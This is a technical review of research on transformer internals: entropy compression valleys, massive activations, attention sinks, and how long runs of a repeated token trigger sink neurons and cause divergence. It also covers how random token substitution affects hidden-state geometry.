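In many autoregressive transformers, which predict each token from the ones before it, prompt entropy on ordinary text drops in the middle layers and recovers towards the output. Skean and colleagues call this a compression valley and think the model filters out unnecessary detail there. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, instead trace it to massive activations. These are hidden-state values at least a thousand times larger than typical ones that occur on a few tokens, usually including the first.

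Massive activations tend to accompany attention sinks, which are tokens that receive a head's attention when it has nothing useful to attend to. A head's attention weights have to add up to one, so the weight must go somewhere even then. Many heads put most of it on the first token, whatever that token is. The first token's value vector is close to zero in these heads, so attending to it adds almost nothing to their output.

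Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues ran 7,500 maths word problems through six models: Pythia 410M and 6.9B, Llama 3 8B, Qwen2 7B, Gemma 7B and Bloom 1.7B. At each layer they recorded prompt entropy, the length of the first token's hidden state, and the share of heads that acted as attention sinks, giving the first token at least 30% of their attention on average. At the layers where the first token's length jumped by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, entropy dropped and sinks appeared. In Gemma 7B, the same imbalance in length arose because the other tokens' vectors shrank.

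The layer-to-layer changes in length and entropy had an average correlation of −0.9 across models. That figure probably depends on one or two large jumps per model, so the interventions described below are stronger evidence. The pattern held for code, web prose and harder maths problems. It also appeared in three models of 70 to 120 billion parameters, though only on a single prompt.

In Pythia-410M, the jump comes at layer 5 whatever the input. Since the valley appears even in prompts without repetition, only any deepening of it as p rises could be a response to repetition.

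Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also prove that a long enough vector forces entropy down. Let M be the squared length of the first token's hidden state and R the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. Let α measure how closely the others line up with the first token, from 0 if they are all perpendicular to it to 1 if they are all parallel. The largest eigenvalue λ₁ of the Gram matrix is the most squared length that any single direction can capture. The first token's own direction already captures all of M and a share α of R, so

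λ₁ ≥ M + αR

Dividing by the total, M + R, gives a minimum share s = (M + αR) / (M + R) for the top direction. Entropy is highest when the remaining share is spread evenly over the other r − 1 directions, where r is the rank of the cloud. That gives an upper limit:

S₁ ≤ −s ln s − (1 − s) ln(1 − s) + (1 − s) ln(r − 1)

As M grows relative to R, s approaches 1 and the limit approaches zero, regardless of how the other tokens are arranged. On 100 texts run through Pythia-410M, the limit nearly matched the measured entropy in the layers where the first token dominated. The alignment term αR was small in those layers, so the low entropy came from the length of the first token's vector and not from the tokens lining up.

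To test the cause, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues deleted the feed-forward network's update to the first token at the layers where the massive activation forms. When they did this at the first layer of Llama 3 8B, entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 instead of dropping to 0.02. No heads used the first token as a sink, whereas 85% to 100% normally do. The first token's vector stayed within twice the length of the others, instead of growing to about 100 times as long. Pythia-410M builds its massive activation in stages, and the valley disappeared only when they deleted the updates at layer 0 and at layers 5 to 7.

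They also capped the largest activations directly in Pythia-410M. According to the text, lower caps raised entropy and weakened the sinks. The figure's caption gives the opposite direction for entropy, but only the text's version fits the theory. In some models the sinks persisted after entropy had recovered, so massive activations explain the entropy valley better than they explain the sinks.

The absolute size of these entropies is uncertain because the paper labels its main plots as normalised entropy, which has no unit, but gives the values in bits. For a 1,024-token prompt, a value of 0.5 corresponds to 32 equally strong directions if it is normalised and 1.4 if it is in bits. The contrast between intact and ablated models is large in either case.

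### One long vector among a hundred

Take 100 tokens whose hidden states are all perpendicular. The first has length 100 and the other 99 have length 1. The squared lengths add up to 10,099, so the first token holds 99.0% of the total and each of the others holds about 0.01%. Prompt entropy is

−0.990 ln 0.990 + 99 × 0.000099 × ln 10,099 ≈ 0.10

If all 100 vectors had length 1, the entropy would be 4.61. By this measure, the effective number of directions has fallen from 100 to about 1.1. But the vectors for the 99 ordinary tokens are exactly as far apart as before, so a classifier applied to them would give the same results.

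The upper limit above is also exact in this case. When the first token dominates, a measured entropy close to the limit is little evidence about the other tokens. If the other 99 were all identical, entropy would be 0.06, which would be hard to distinguish from the limit on a plot that runs up to 4.61.

A long first vector therefore makes repetition among the other tokens harder to detect. The table shows how prompt entropy changes as more of the other tokens become identical, for first vectors of different lengths.

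| First token's vector | Other 99 all distinct | 49 of the 99 identical | Other 99 all identical |
|---|---|---|---|
| left out of the measurement | 4.60 | 2.67 | 0 |
| length 1 | 4.61 | 2.70 | 0.06 |
| length 10 | 2.98 | 2.02 | 0.69 |
| length 100 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.06 |

Making the other tokens identical lowers entropy by 4.55 when the first vector has length 1, but by only 0.05 when it has length 100.

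This is a problem for every simple account of the Pythia result. If a massive activation dominated the middle layers as strongly as in the last row, repetition should hardly have changed the curves there, but Skean and colleagues saw a sharp fall. One possibility is that the first token was less dominant in their prompts, so repetition could have more effect. Another is that repetition changed the relative lengths of the vectors. With all the other tokens distinct, lengthening the first vector from 10 to 20 lowers entropy from 2.98 to 1.41, a bigger fall than making half of the other tokens identical. Copies of the repeated token might also develop massive activations, as they can in very long runs. None of these explanations would require the model to discard redundant information.

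Massive activations are a good explanation of why entropy is low in the middle layers, but they don't yet explain why repetition lowers it further. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues didn't test repeated-token prompts. Like Skean and colleagues, they describe the middle layers as discarding redundancy, but their theorem and ablations concern all the token vectors together and don't establish that this happens among the ordinary tokens. They also found that simple classifiers trained on the hidden states usually did best between 25% and 75% of the way through the network. That is easier to understand if the tokens there remain well separated and the low entropy mostly reflects one long vector.

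### Leaving out the first token, or equalising the lengths

Two small changes to the measurement would do much to settle the question. One is to run the prompt as usual but leave the first token's row out of the Gram matrix. Deleting the first token from the prompt wouldn't work, because another token would then come first and might develop the same long vector. The other change is to rescale every hidden state to length 1 before computing entropy. In the example, each change restores the entropy to about 4.6.

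If Skean and colleagues are right, repetition should still reduce entropy more in the middle layers than at layer 0 when the first token is excluded. If the drop came from the length of the first token's vector, this difference should disappear.

Rescaling is safer than leaving out the first token when several tokens have long vectors, because leaving out only the first would miss the rest. However, rescaling gives a token with a tiny, noisy vector as much weight as any other. Reporting both versions alongside the usual one would take little extra computation, because all three use the same hidden states.

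Skean and colleagues' results on ordinary text come close to this test. They measured entropy at each step within a layer and found only mild compression after the normalisation before attention and in the raw outputs of attention and the feed-forward network. Entropy dropped markedly where the layer adds those outputs to the running hidden state, which they took as a sign that the addition filters out noise. A massive activation would produce the same pattern. Once a layer has written a huge vector onto the first token, every later addition carries it forward, while the individual updates need not contain it. The normalisation step brings the vectors to similar lengths, so the mild compression there suggests that much of the valley would disappear after rescaling.

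*How Language Models Compress and Compare* (Eliasof, 2026) compares normalisations more broadly, across 14 models from the Pythia, SmolLM, Qwen and Mistral families and nearly 20,000 combinations of model and multiple-choice prompt. Eliasof sampled each model at five depths and counted how often effective rank, the exponential of an entropy computed from the eigenvalues, was lowest at one of the three interior depths.

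| Version of the cloud | Lowest at an interior depth |
|---|---|
| Mean subtracted | 99.97% of prompts |
| Mean subtracted, then each vector rescaled | 91.3% |
| Neither | 85.7% |

The middle row is weak evidence that the valley survives rescaling, because a minimum placed at random among five depths would be interior 60% of the time, and the percentages don't measure how deep the valley is. Subtracting the mean before rescaling also leaves part of the long vector's influence in the result. In the example above, the mean of the 100 tokens has a length of about 1 along the first token's direction. Subtracting it gives each of the other 99 tokens an equal component in that direction, and rescaling afterwards doesn't remove it. The cosine similarity between any two of them rises from 0 to about 0.5, and the entropy is 2.95 instead of 4.6. Eliasof doesn't report the informative version, which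 is rescaling without subtracting the mean.

Eliasof's other measurements fit the massive-activation account fairly well. At the low point, attention raised effective rank by about 5% on average and the feed-forward network lowered it by about 7%, with the same directions in both models and all three datasets tested. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also found that the feed-forward network creates massive activations. In Pythia-410M, the depth profile was nearly flat before training and the dip developed later, so repeated tokens should lower effective rank in an untrained copy without producing the dip.

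### Models do detect repetition

There is good evidence that language models detect repetition, and this evidence doesn't depend on entropy. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) describes the classic example, the induction head, which is an attention head that continues a pattern from earlier in the prompt. If "Mint records" has already appeared and the current token is "Mint", the head attends to the earlier "records" and makes it more likely as the next token.

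This takes at least two steps. A head in an earlier layer adds information about the preceding token to each hidden state, so the vector for "records" includes some information about "Mint". The induction head then uses this information to attend to a position whose preceding token matches the current one, and copies the token at that position.

Olsson and colleagues tested for induction heads with a sequence of random tokens followed by the same sequence again. Random tokens have no grammar or subject matter to help with prediction, so a model that predicts the second copy well must be using the first.

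An induction head relies on differences between copies of a repeated token, so the model can detect a repeated pattern this way without merging the copies. For example, two copies of "Mint" with different neighbours have to carry different traces of those neighbours. Early layers that supply these traces push the copies apart, which would tend to raise prompt entropy. Prompt entropy could therefore rise or fall as the model gets better at predicting repeated text, so a fall alone can't show that the model has recognised anything.

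The repeated random sequence would also make a better stress test than a single repeated token. If 50 distinct tokens with perpendicular embeddings appear twice, entropy at layer 0 is ln 50, or 3.91, compared with 4.61 for 100 distinct tokens. Repeating the tokens therefore lowers the entropy at layer 0 by only 0.69, and the prompt contains no long runs of one token. A wider gap in deeper layers, after rescaling, would be evidence that the model represents repeated material more compactly.

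More recently, *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examined hidden states to study why models get stuck repeating themselves when they generate text. The paper used sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to break a hidden state down into a small number of active components called features. The study covered GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B.

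To choose which layers to examine, the researchers gave each model eight prompts such as "He hit Jack Jack Jack Jack Jack" and calculated how much each layer favoured "Jack" over "Jackson" as the next token. The intermediate and final layers contributed most. In the two highest-scoring layers, the researchers raised the activation of one feature at a time to 1.5 to 2 times its original value and scored how repetitive the generated text became. Strengthening some features increased repetition. Switching those features off reduced it and, according to the paper, did not harm the model's performance.

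These interventions are good evidence that some features help to produce repetition. They are weaker evidence about how a model represents repetition already in its prompt, since a feature could promote repeated output without responding to repeated input. Yao and colleagues searched for features only in the layers that the "Jack" step selected, so their conclusion that the features are mainly in the intermediate and final layers depends on that step. The overlap with the middle-layer fall in Pythia suggests a connection, but nobody has shown that these features cause the fall.

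### Pythia, Mamba and BERT

If massive activations and attention sinks create the valley, models without causal attention might not have one. Skean and colleagues compared Pythia-410M, Mamba 370M and BERT-base on ordinary WikiText prompts. BERT is an older transformer that processes a whole text at once and learns by filling in masked words. Mamba is a state-space model with no attention. It processes text from left to right and carries earlier information forward in a state that it updates at every token.

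| Model | How it reads | Prompt entropy across layers on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | left to right, with attention | strong dip in the middle |
| Mamba 370M | left to right, with a running state | flatter, according to the text |
| BERT-base | both directions, with attention | high throughout |

The result for Mamba is less certain than the table suggests. The text of the 2025 paper describes Mamba's curves as flat and uniform, but a figure caption groups Mamba with Pythia as showing pronounced changes in the middle layers. The text and caption of the 2024 paper both describe Mamba as the more stable of the two, so a flat curve is the better-supported description. In that paper, Skean and colleagues also saw no sign of similar compression in Mamba2-8B, a larger model of the same type.

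Skean and colleagues conclude that autoregressive training causes the valley. They support this with image models. AIM, which predicts image patches in sequence, has a valley, while several models trained in other ways do not. But Mamba is also trained to predict the next token, so if its curve really is flat, autoregressive training isn't enough to cause the valley. A cause that involves attention, such as attention sinks and massive activations, would then look more likely.

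The causal mask isn't a sufficient explanation either. LLM2Vec lets Llama 3 8B attend in both directions and then trains it further. One version had higher prompt entropy than the original Llama, and another, with an extra stage of supervised training, had lower entropy. BERT differs from Pythia in its training data and training task as well as in how it attends, so comparing the two can't separate these causes. Mamba is a closer match because it and Pythia were both trained on the Pile, but its architecture differs in more than the lack of attention. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues studied only decoder-only transformers, the type Pythia belongs to.

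Skean and colleagues ran the repetition test only on Pythia-410M, so their papers contain no matching curves for Mamba or BERT. Mamba would be more informative to test. It has no attention, and therefore no attention sinks, and its curve on clean text is flat, so a fall in the middle layers would be easy to see. If repetition lowered Mamba's entropy more in the middle than at layer 0, the effect could not depend on attention sinks, which would support the idea that models compress repeated material. If the fall were about the same at every depth, the tokens themselves would be enough to explain it.

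## Why do long runs of one token send a model off course?

A language model asked to repeat one word many times may do so for a while and then switch to unrelated text. Nasr and colleagues described this failure, known as repeated-token divergence, in 2023. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) traced it to the circuit that turns the first token into an attention sink. That circuit normally acts on one position, but a long run of one token can activate it at hundreds of positions.

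### How the first token gets its mark

Yona and colleagues worked out the mechanism mainly in Llama 2 7B, starting with the first attention layer. There, a token's query is nearly perpendicular to its own key, so its attention score with itself is low and most of its attention goes to other tokens. The first token can attend only to itself, so its attention output depends only on its own value vector. Every later token's output normally mixes the values of several tokens.

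This difference marks the first token. After the first attention layer, a flat boundary separates the hidden states of first tokens from those of later tokens, and a single neuron in the next feed-forward network distinguishes the two groups perfectly. The mark reflects only whether attention mixed anything else into the token, not the token's position number.

In the next layer, two neurons that Yona and colleagues call sink neurons respond to the mark by adding very large values to the first token's hidden state. The token now has a massive activation, and heads in later layers give it a large share of their attention.

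Long runs interfere with the marking step. All copies of a token have the same value vector in Llama 2's first layer, so averaging them gives that same vector. A token deep inside a long run therefore gets almost the same attention output as a token with nothing before it. The sink neurons activate for it too, its hidden state grows, and later heads attend to it as they would to a first token.

### How long a run has to be

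The two outputs are only almost the same because something usually precedes the run, such as a beginning-of-sequence token and an instruction. Suppose this prefix has k tokens, the run has n copies, and the last copy's attention scores all lie between −B and B. Softmax gives a token with score s a weight proportional to eˢ. The prefix therefore gets the most attention when each of its tokens scores B and each copy scores −B:

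prefix share ≤ k e^B / (k e^B + n e^(−B)) = k e^(2B) / (k e^(2B) + n)

The table uses a prefix of five tokens and B = 2, which makes k e^(2B) about 273.

| Copies in the run | Prefix share if all scores are equal | Highest possible prefix share |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 9.1% | 84.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 21% |
| 10,000 | 0.05% | 3% |

The first-layer heads in Llama 2 score other tokens higher than copies of the same token, so the real share should be well above the values in the equal-score column. This helps explain why divergence takes hundreds or thousands of copies.

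Let ε be the prefix share and v the value vector of the repeated token. The attention output for the last copy is (1 − ε)v + εu, where u is a weighted average of the prefix's value vectors. For the token alone, the output is v. If no value vector is longer than r, the two outputs differ by at most 2rε, which shrinks at least as fast as 1/n. The layer then adds the same embedding to both and applies the same continuous feed-forward network. Therefore, as the run grows, the last copy's hidden state after the first layer converges to that of the token alone. Yona and colleagues prove this with a slightly looser bound.

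The result requires a prefix of fixed length and attention scores that stay bounded as the run grows. In the first layer, a finite vocabulary and a bounded position encoding guarantee this bound. The value vectors must also not depend on position. This condition holds for Llama, Mistral and Pythia, whose rotary encoding rotates queries and keys, but not for GPT-2, which adds a position vector to each embedding. The result also does not cover partial repetition at a fixed rate p, because the number of other tokens then grows with the prompt.

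The proof for deeper layers has a gap. It treats the last token's output at each layer as a function of that token's hidden state alone, but the last token also attends to earlier copies, and those near the start of the run have not yet converged. Counting these early copies as part of the prefix can close the gap. Their number is fixed for any chosen tolerance, so their share of attention still goes to zero as the run grows, provided the attention scores stay bounded at every layer.

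But the repaired argument gives very weak guarantees at realistic lengths. In the example, the first layer needs 10,000 copies to bring the prefix share down to 3%. If those copies count as prefix in the second layer, the same bound requires about 20 million more. Llama 2 accepts only 4,096 tokens. The theorem is therefore most useful for the first layer, where the marking happens.

Measurements of the first attention layer show much faster convergence than the worst case. Yona and colleagues gave Llama 2 a short prefix followed by 500 copies of one word, and did this for four words. They compared the layer's output with its output for the word alone, and the difference shrank clearly within the 500 copies.

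An experimenter can measure all run lengths in one forward pass over the longest run. Because of the causal mask, the 300th copy in a run of 4,000 has the same hidden states as the last copy in a run of 300 after the same prefix. Plotting the hidden-state norm against position would therefore show where the massive activations begin.

### Representational collapse

Barbero, Banino and colleagues had already proved a related result, representational collapse, in *Transformers need glasses!* (2024). They compare a sequence with the same sequence plus one more copy of its last token. As the sequences grow, their final hidden states become arbitrarily close. A model with limited numerical precision must therefore eventually give the same answer for both, which in a counting task is wrong for at least one of them.

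The convergence result implies this collapse for a run after a fixed prefix, because runs of n and n + 1 copies both approach the state of the single token and therefore approach each other. Barbero and colleagues also cover sequences in which the text before the last token keeps growing, but they then assume that position information fades to zero with distance. Rotary encoding doesn't guarantee this, since a rotation doesn't fade. Barbero and colleagues also construct a case in which two patterns of attention scores, offset by one position, produce attention weights that don't converge, however long the sequence gets.

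In Gemma 7B, Barbero and colleagues measured the difference between the final hidden states for two strings of identical digits, one a digit longer than the other. At around 50 digits, the difference fell close to the limit of numerical precision. It shrank more slowly when the digits varied. In a copying task, adding a comma after every third digit kept the two states clearly different.

A model could lose count at fifty digits even though divergence takes hundreds or thousands of copies, because distinguishing n copies from n + 1 is a different problem from distinguishing n copies from one. Under the worst-case bound in the table, the prefix still holds 84.5% of the attention at 50 copies and 84.3% at 51. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that many models use, both shares round to 0.844, so the model could fail to tell the two runs apart even though neither is close to resembling a single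 token.

Collapse alone would explain miscounting better than it would explain a switch to unrelated text. But if convergence extends through all the layers, the prediction after a very long run must approach the prediction after that one word with no instruction before it. The model would then continue as if a new text had just begun. The sink circuit could also cause this failure. If the copies in a run also take on the near-zero value vectors of a normal sink, heads that attend to them would get little information about which word to repeat. This is an inference, and Yona and colleagues' interventions test the sink neurons but do not measure this loss of information.

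### Switching off the sink neurons

To find the neurons, Yona and colleagues ranked feed-forward neurons by how much each added to the hidden state of the beginning-of-sequence token, then set the output of the top candidates to zero. In Llama 2, this greatly reduced the norms of the hidden states for the beginning-of-sequence token and for tokens in runs of 1,200 copies. Similar ablations worked in the three other models they examined.

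| Model | Copies needed to create a sink | Sink neurons | Where they are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | 450 | 1 | third layer |
| Llama 2 7B | 1,000 | 2 | second layer |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 1,200 | 2 | second layer |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 4,000 | 2 | second layer |

A small difference between the models could explain the ninefold range in run length, because the required run length n grows exponentially with the gap between the scores of prefix tokens and copies. If the same prefix share triggered the neurons in every model, increasing that gap by 2.2 would raise n from 450 to 4,000. Other differences, such as how sharply the neurons respond, could also matter.

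The ablations are strong evidence that the same neurons enlarge the representations of the first token and the repeated ones. Yona and colleagues say that the first layer's behaviour was unique to Llama 2, so the other models may mark the first token differently.

Some tokens never became sinks in Llama 2, however often they were repeated in the tests. The convergence result applies to every token, so for each exception, either the run was too short or the token doesn't trigger the sink neurons even when it stands alone at the start of a prompt. Running the token by itself, with no beginning-of-sequence token, would show which explanation is right.

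Yona and colleagues propose a repair that keeps the first token's massive activation but prevents new ones. While the model reads a prompt, their code takes a sink neuron's activation at the second token, which is normally low, and copies it to every later position. It then holds the neuron at that value while the model generates text. In the examples they give, the repaired model kept repeating the word instead of diverging. This is good evidence that the sink neurons contribute to the failure, since the run of repeated tokens and the instruction were unchanged.

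The repair depends on the second token having a normal activation. If a prompt had no beginning-of-sequence token and repeated one word throughout, the second token would already have the high activation, and the code would copy it everywhere. Yona and colleagues don't report a success rate over a large set of prompts, so it is unclear how often the repair fails.

They did measure its effect on five standard multiple-choice benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. Each cell gives the score before and after the repair.

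| Benchmark | Llama 1 7B | Llama 2 7B | Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 29.81 → 29.93 | 41.20 → 42.17 | 53.41 → 52.58 |
| HellaSwag | 56.97 → 56.95 | 57.12 → 57.13 | 56.23 → 55.75 |
| TruthfulQA | 31.21 → 29.38 | 34.15 → 34.39 | 53.37 → 52.26 |
| WinoGrande | 69.93 → 69.93 | 68.98 → 69.06 | 69.30 → 68.82 |
| AI2-ARC | 41.89 → 42.15 | 43.52 → 43.34 | 50.17 → 49.66 |

Yona and colleagues call the changes negligible. That is fair for Llama 2, whose average rose by 0.2 points. Mistral lost between 0.5 and 1.1 points on each of the five benchmarks, which looks more like a small real decline than noise. The largest single change was Llama 1's drop of 1.8 points on TruthfulQA.

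Long runs of one token have also led models to emit text from their training data, but the link between attention sinks and this leakage remains unexplained. Filtering out exact repeats is not a full remedy because other inputs can activate the same neurons.

### Evidence from other models

In *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024) tested the simplest case, one random token repeated for the whole prompt with nothing before it. They measured the share of heads that used the first token as a sink, again with a threshold of 30% of attention. In Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, the share was 92% to 99% on natural text and zero with one repeated token.

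The figure is zero because every copy has a massive activation, and attention spreads too thinly across the copies for any one of them to count as a sink. In GPT2-XL, whose position vectors make the copies different from the start, the figure fell only from 77% to 62%. The assumption about position predicts this contrast, although GPT2-XL also differs from the other models in size and training.

*It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks* (Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues, 2026) tests the marking step more directly. In 64-token passages from WikiText, the experiment forced the 16th token to attend only to itself, as the first token must. If an unmixed attention output is the mark, this token should become a sink despite its position. The first two columns of numbers below show the share of heads that used it as a sink.

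Kiya and colleagues also tested sequences of a repeated token in which only the second token was different. The last column shows how many attention heads used the first token as a sink in these sequences.

| Model | Token 16, normal attention | Token 16, attending only to itself | First token, one different token in the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 1% | 84% | 80% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0% | 74% | 80% |
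| Qwen2 7B | 0% | 51% | 54% |
| Pythia 1B | 0% | 47% | 0% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 4% | 15% | 16% |

Forcing self-attention in the first three layers alone produced at least 90% of the full effect in every model. Changing the first token's position encoding had little effect in four models and raised the figure in Mistral, so the first token doesn't seem to become an attention sink because of the encoding for position 1.

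When the run contained no different token, Llama 3.2 3B developed massive activations at every position. When one different token appeared near the start, the copies before it still had massive activations, but the copies after it did not. This fits the bound on the prefix share, because about 60 copies are too few to make the contribution of even one earlier token negligible if that token attracts attention. The result also suggests why Barbero and colleagues' commas helped, since the commas kept adding different values to the average.

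Pythia 1B is a partial exception. Isolating a token in ordinary text made that token a sink, but repeating tokens had almost no such effect, and Kiya and colleagues don't know why. Skean and colleagues saw prompt entropy fall when they repeated tokens in the smaller Pythia-410M. If the smaller model behaves the same way as Pythia 1B, massive activations on the copies are less likely to have caused that fall.

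Other research supports parts of the mechanism. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces the first-token sink to a circuit that spans two transformer blocks and needs causal attention but no meaningful content. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) reports that in nearly all the models tested, attention acts on an isolated first token as a fixed linear map and pushes it in a direction that triggers a massive activation. Full stops and line breaks can trigger one similarly when heads make them attend mostly to themselves. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) reports that massive activations emerge abruptly within one layer. This fits the small groups of sink neurons better than it fits Pythia-410M, where massive activations form in stages.

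None of this work replicates the whole chain, from a long run through the sink neurons to unrelated output, in a model released in 2025 or 2026. Kiya and colleagues used five models released in 2023 and 2024. Chroma, a company that makes a database for AI applications, tested 18 models in 2025, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, and found that they got worse at copying series of repeated words as the series grew longer. These tests show a similar weakness in newer models but don't identify its cause.

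Repetition can also affect a model without this mechanism. In *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains* (2025), inserting 55 copies of an irrelevant word before a question improved performance. *When More Becomes Less* (2026) examines how repeated blocks in a prompt affect retrieval and notes a resemblance to attention sinks, but does not claim that the mechanism is the same.

### Would a model without sinks be immune?

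Several newer designs weaken or remove attention sinks. Gated attention multiplies the output of each head by a number that depends on the current token, so a head can contribute almost nothing without sending its attention to the first token. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Abdus Salam and Uddin, 2026) cites results by Qiu and colleagues for a model with 15 billion parameters. Gating cut the share of attention going to the first token from 46.7% to 4.8%, and the average largest activation from about 1,053 to about 94. Rizwan and colleagues didn't see the same benefit in their own models, which have only about a million parameters.

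Even if gating prevents divergence, it shouldn't prevent representational collapse. The gate acts after softmax has averaged the values, and in the first layer it is the same for every copy of a token, so a long run would still converge there to the state of a single token. But the model might have no sink neurons to respond to that state, so it could keep repeating the word correctly and still miscount the run.

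Gu and colleagues replaced softmax with sigmoid attention, in which the weights don't have to add up to one. Their models, with up to a billion parameters, developed no sinks. The convergence argument fails for this design because n copies contribute a sum that grows with n, rather than an average that stays the same. Long runs could still cause problems by making attention outputs much larger than any produced in training.

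Linear attention layers, which keep a running state of fixed size, may lose the instruction faster. Rizwan and colleagues describe Kimi K3, a recent model in which 69 of 93 layers use linear attention and the other 24 use gated softmax attention. The simplified linear layer they trained multiplies its state by a learned factor at each token, then adds the new token's contribution. At a factor of 0.99, only 0.004% of the prefix's contribution would remain after 1,000 copies. Kimi K3 would not necessarily fail, because the factor can be closer to one and the softmax layers can still read the prefix directly.

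Removing attention may not remove sinks either. *First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (2026) reports that the first token dominates a comparable measure of influence in Mamba, and more strongly in deeper layers. Mamba is therefore less clean as a control for repetition tests than its lack of attention suggests. An experimenter would need to measure its first-token effect alongside prompt entropy, and extend the run well beyond the few dozen tokens of a short WikiText prompt.

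## What does random substitution do to a model's layers?

Random substitution makes a prompt more varied, and in three experiments it also spread out the hidden states. In one, the effect was mainly in the first few layers, while in another it also appeared in the second half of the model.

Skean and colleagues (2025) put random tokens into WikiText prompts for Pythia-410M and found that prompt entropy rose with the corruption rate, most in the initial layers. They conclude that deeper layers "appear more robust" to this kind of noise.

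Viswanathan and colleagues replaced whole words in WikiText and measured intrinsic dimension in Llama 3 8B. The average across layers rose with each additional 10% of words replaced, and was clearly above the baseline at 10%. Within individual layers, the rise typically levelled off once about 40% to 60% of words were replaced. Of the model's 32 layers, the gap between intact and corrupted text was widest near layers 3 to 9 and 19 to 29.

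The text lengths and neighbourhood scales in the Llama experiment are unclear. A caption describes the texts as sentences, but sentences would be far shorter than the 500 or so tokens that Viswanathan and colleagues recommend for a reliable estimate. They also label their three neighbourhood scales 2, 3 and 4. They normally set the farther neighbour's rank to twice the nearer one's, so that rank can't be 3, and the labels are probably positions in the series 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on.

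In *How Perturbations Propagate*, Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared the effects of six kinds of text corruption on GPT-2. They used 300 passages from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, each cut to 128 tokens. They estimated intrinsic dimension with TwoNN at corruption rates of 5%, 30% and 50%. Replacing tokens with random ones raised the estimate more than any other corruption. Random characters and simulated typing errors lowered it in the early layers at the higher rates.

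| Study | Model | Replacement | Rates | Measure | Where the rise was largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skean and colleagues | Pythia-410M | random tokens for tokens | varied from 0 to 1 | prompt entropy | first few layers |
| Viswanathan and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | unrelated words for words | 10% to 100% | intrinsic dimension (GRIDE) | about layers 3–9 and 19–29 |
| Chan and colleagues | GPT-2 | random tokens for tokens | 5%, 30%, 50% | intrinsic dimension (TwoNN) | no layers singled out |

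The GPT-2 result may describe a different kind of cloud from the other two. Chan and colleagues look for each token's nearest neighbours "within the batch". If a batch holds several passages, a word's nearest neighbour may be the same word in another passage, and the estimate no longer describes the shape of a single prompt.

### Why deep layers look robust in Pythia but not in Llama

The choice of measure could explain the disagreement about deep layers, because a massive activation hides changes in prompt entropy but has little effect on intrinsic dimension.

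Suppose the first token's vector is perpendicular to all the others and holds a share s of the total squared length. Prompt entropy then splits into two parts:

S₁ = −s ln s − (1 − s) ln(1 − s) + (1 − s) S_rest

where S_rest is the entropy of the other tokens on their own. If random substitution raises S_rest and leaves s unchanged, the entropy of the whole prompt rises by only 1 − s times as much.

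In the 100-token prompt with repeated words from the earlier examples, replacing every token with a new one raises entropy by 0.81 at layer 0. If the first token's vector were ten times as long as the others, the same change among the other tokens would raise total entropy by about 0.40, and if it were a hundred times as long, by about 0.008. Pythia-410M's first token develops its massive activation at layer 5. The layers above could therefore look almost unaffected by random tokens even if the other hidden states had spread out as much as they did at layer 0.

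Intrinsic dimension avoids this problem because the long vector is too far away to be a near neighbour of any other token. The vector adds one ratio to the estimate and leaves the others unchanged. Llama 3 8B also has a massive activation, and its prompt entropy drops almost to zero in the middle layers, but intrinsic dimension can still show a change there.

The two models could therefore respond to noise in the same way and still produce the published results. They could also respond differently, since Llama 3 8B is about twenty times as large as the Pythia model and the two experiments replaced different units of text. Computing both measures from the same hidden states would help distinguish these cases. If entropy in Pythia's deeper layers rose clearly once every vector was scaled to the same length, their apparent robustness would be an effect of the measure.

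### More distinct tokens

The Pythia and Llama studies both find that early layers respond to random substitution. The simplest explanation is that the corrupted prompt contains more distinct tokens, which by itself raises prompt entropy at layer 0, and that the first few layers do too little processing to change that difference much.

Losing repeated words can also raise intrinsic dimension. Copies of a word are probably still close neighbours in the early layers, and TwoNN gives a low estimate when many tokens have one very close neighbour and a second that is much farther away.

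Take 128 tokens, 20 of which form ten pairs. Each paired token is five times as far from its second-nearest neighbour as from its partner. The other 108 tokens have the ratios typical of a 15-dimensional cloud. TwoNN, in the form that Chan and colleagues use, divides the number of points by the sum of the logarithms of the ratios:

d = 128 / (20 × ln 5 + 108/15) = 3.2

The ten pairs lower the estimate from 15 to 3.2. Random substitution breaks a pair unless both tokens survive, which happens with probability (1 − p)². The next table assumes that every broken pair leaves two ordinary tokens.

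| Corruption rate | Tokens still in pairs, on average | Estimated dimension |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 3.2 |
| 5% | 18.1 | 3.5 |
| 30% | 9.8 | 5.4 |
| 50% | 5 | 7.9 |
| 100% | 0 | 15 |

The estimate rises at every step, although the calculation doesn't use the words' meanings. Words that occur three or four times would have a similar effect with GRIDE at a scaling of 4, which compares the fourth neighbour with the second.

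This explanation fits the Llama result less well. About 60% of the rise in the example occurs at corruption rates above 50%. But Viswanathan and colleagues saw little further rise in most layers once corruption passed 40% to 60%. Something other than the loss of near-copies probably contributed, unless the distances between copies in Llama are very different from those in the example.

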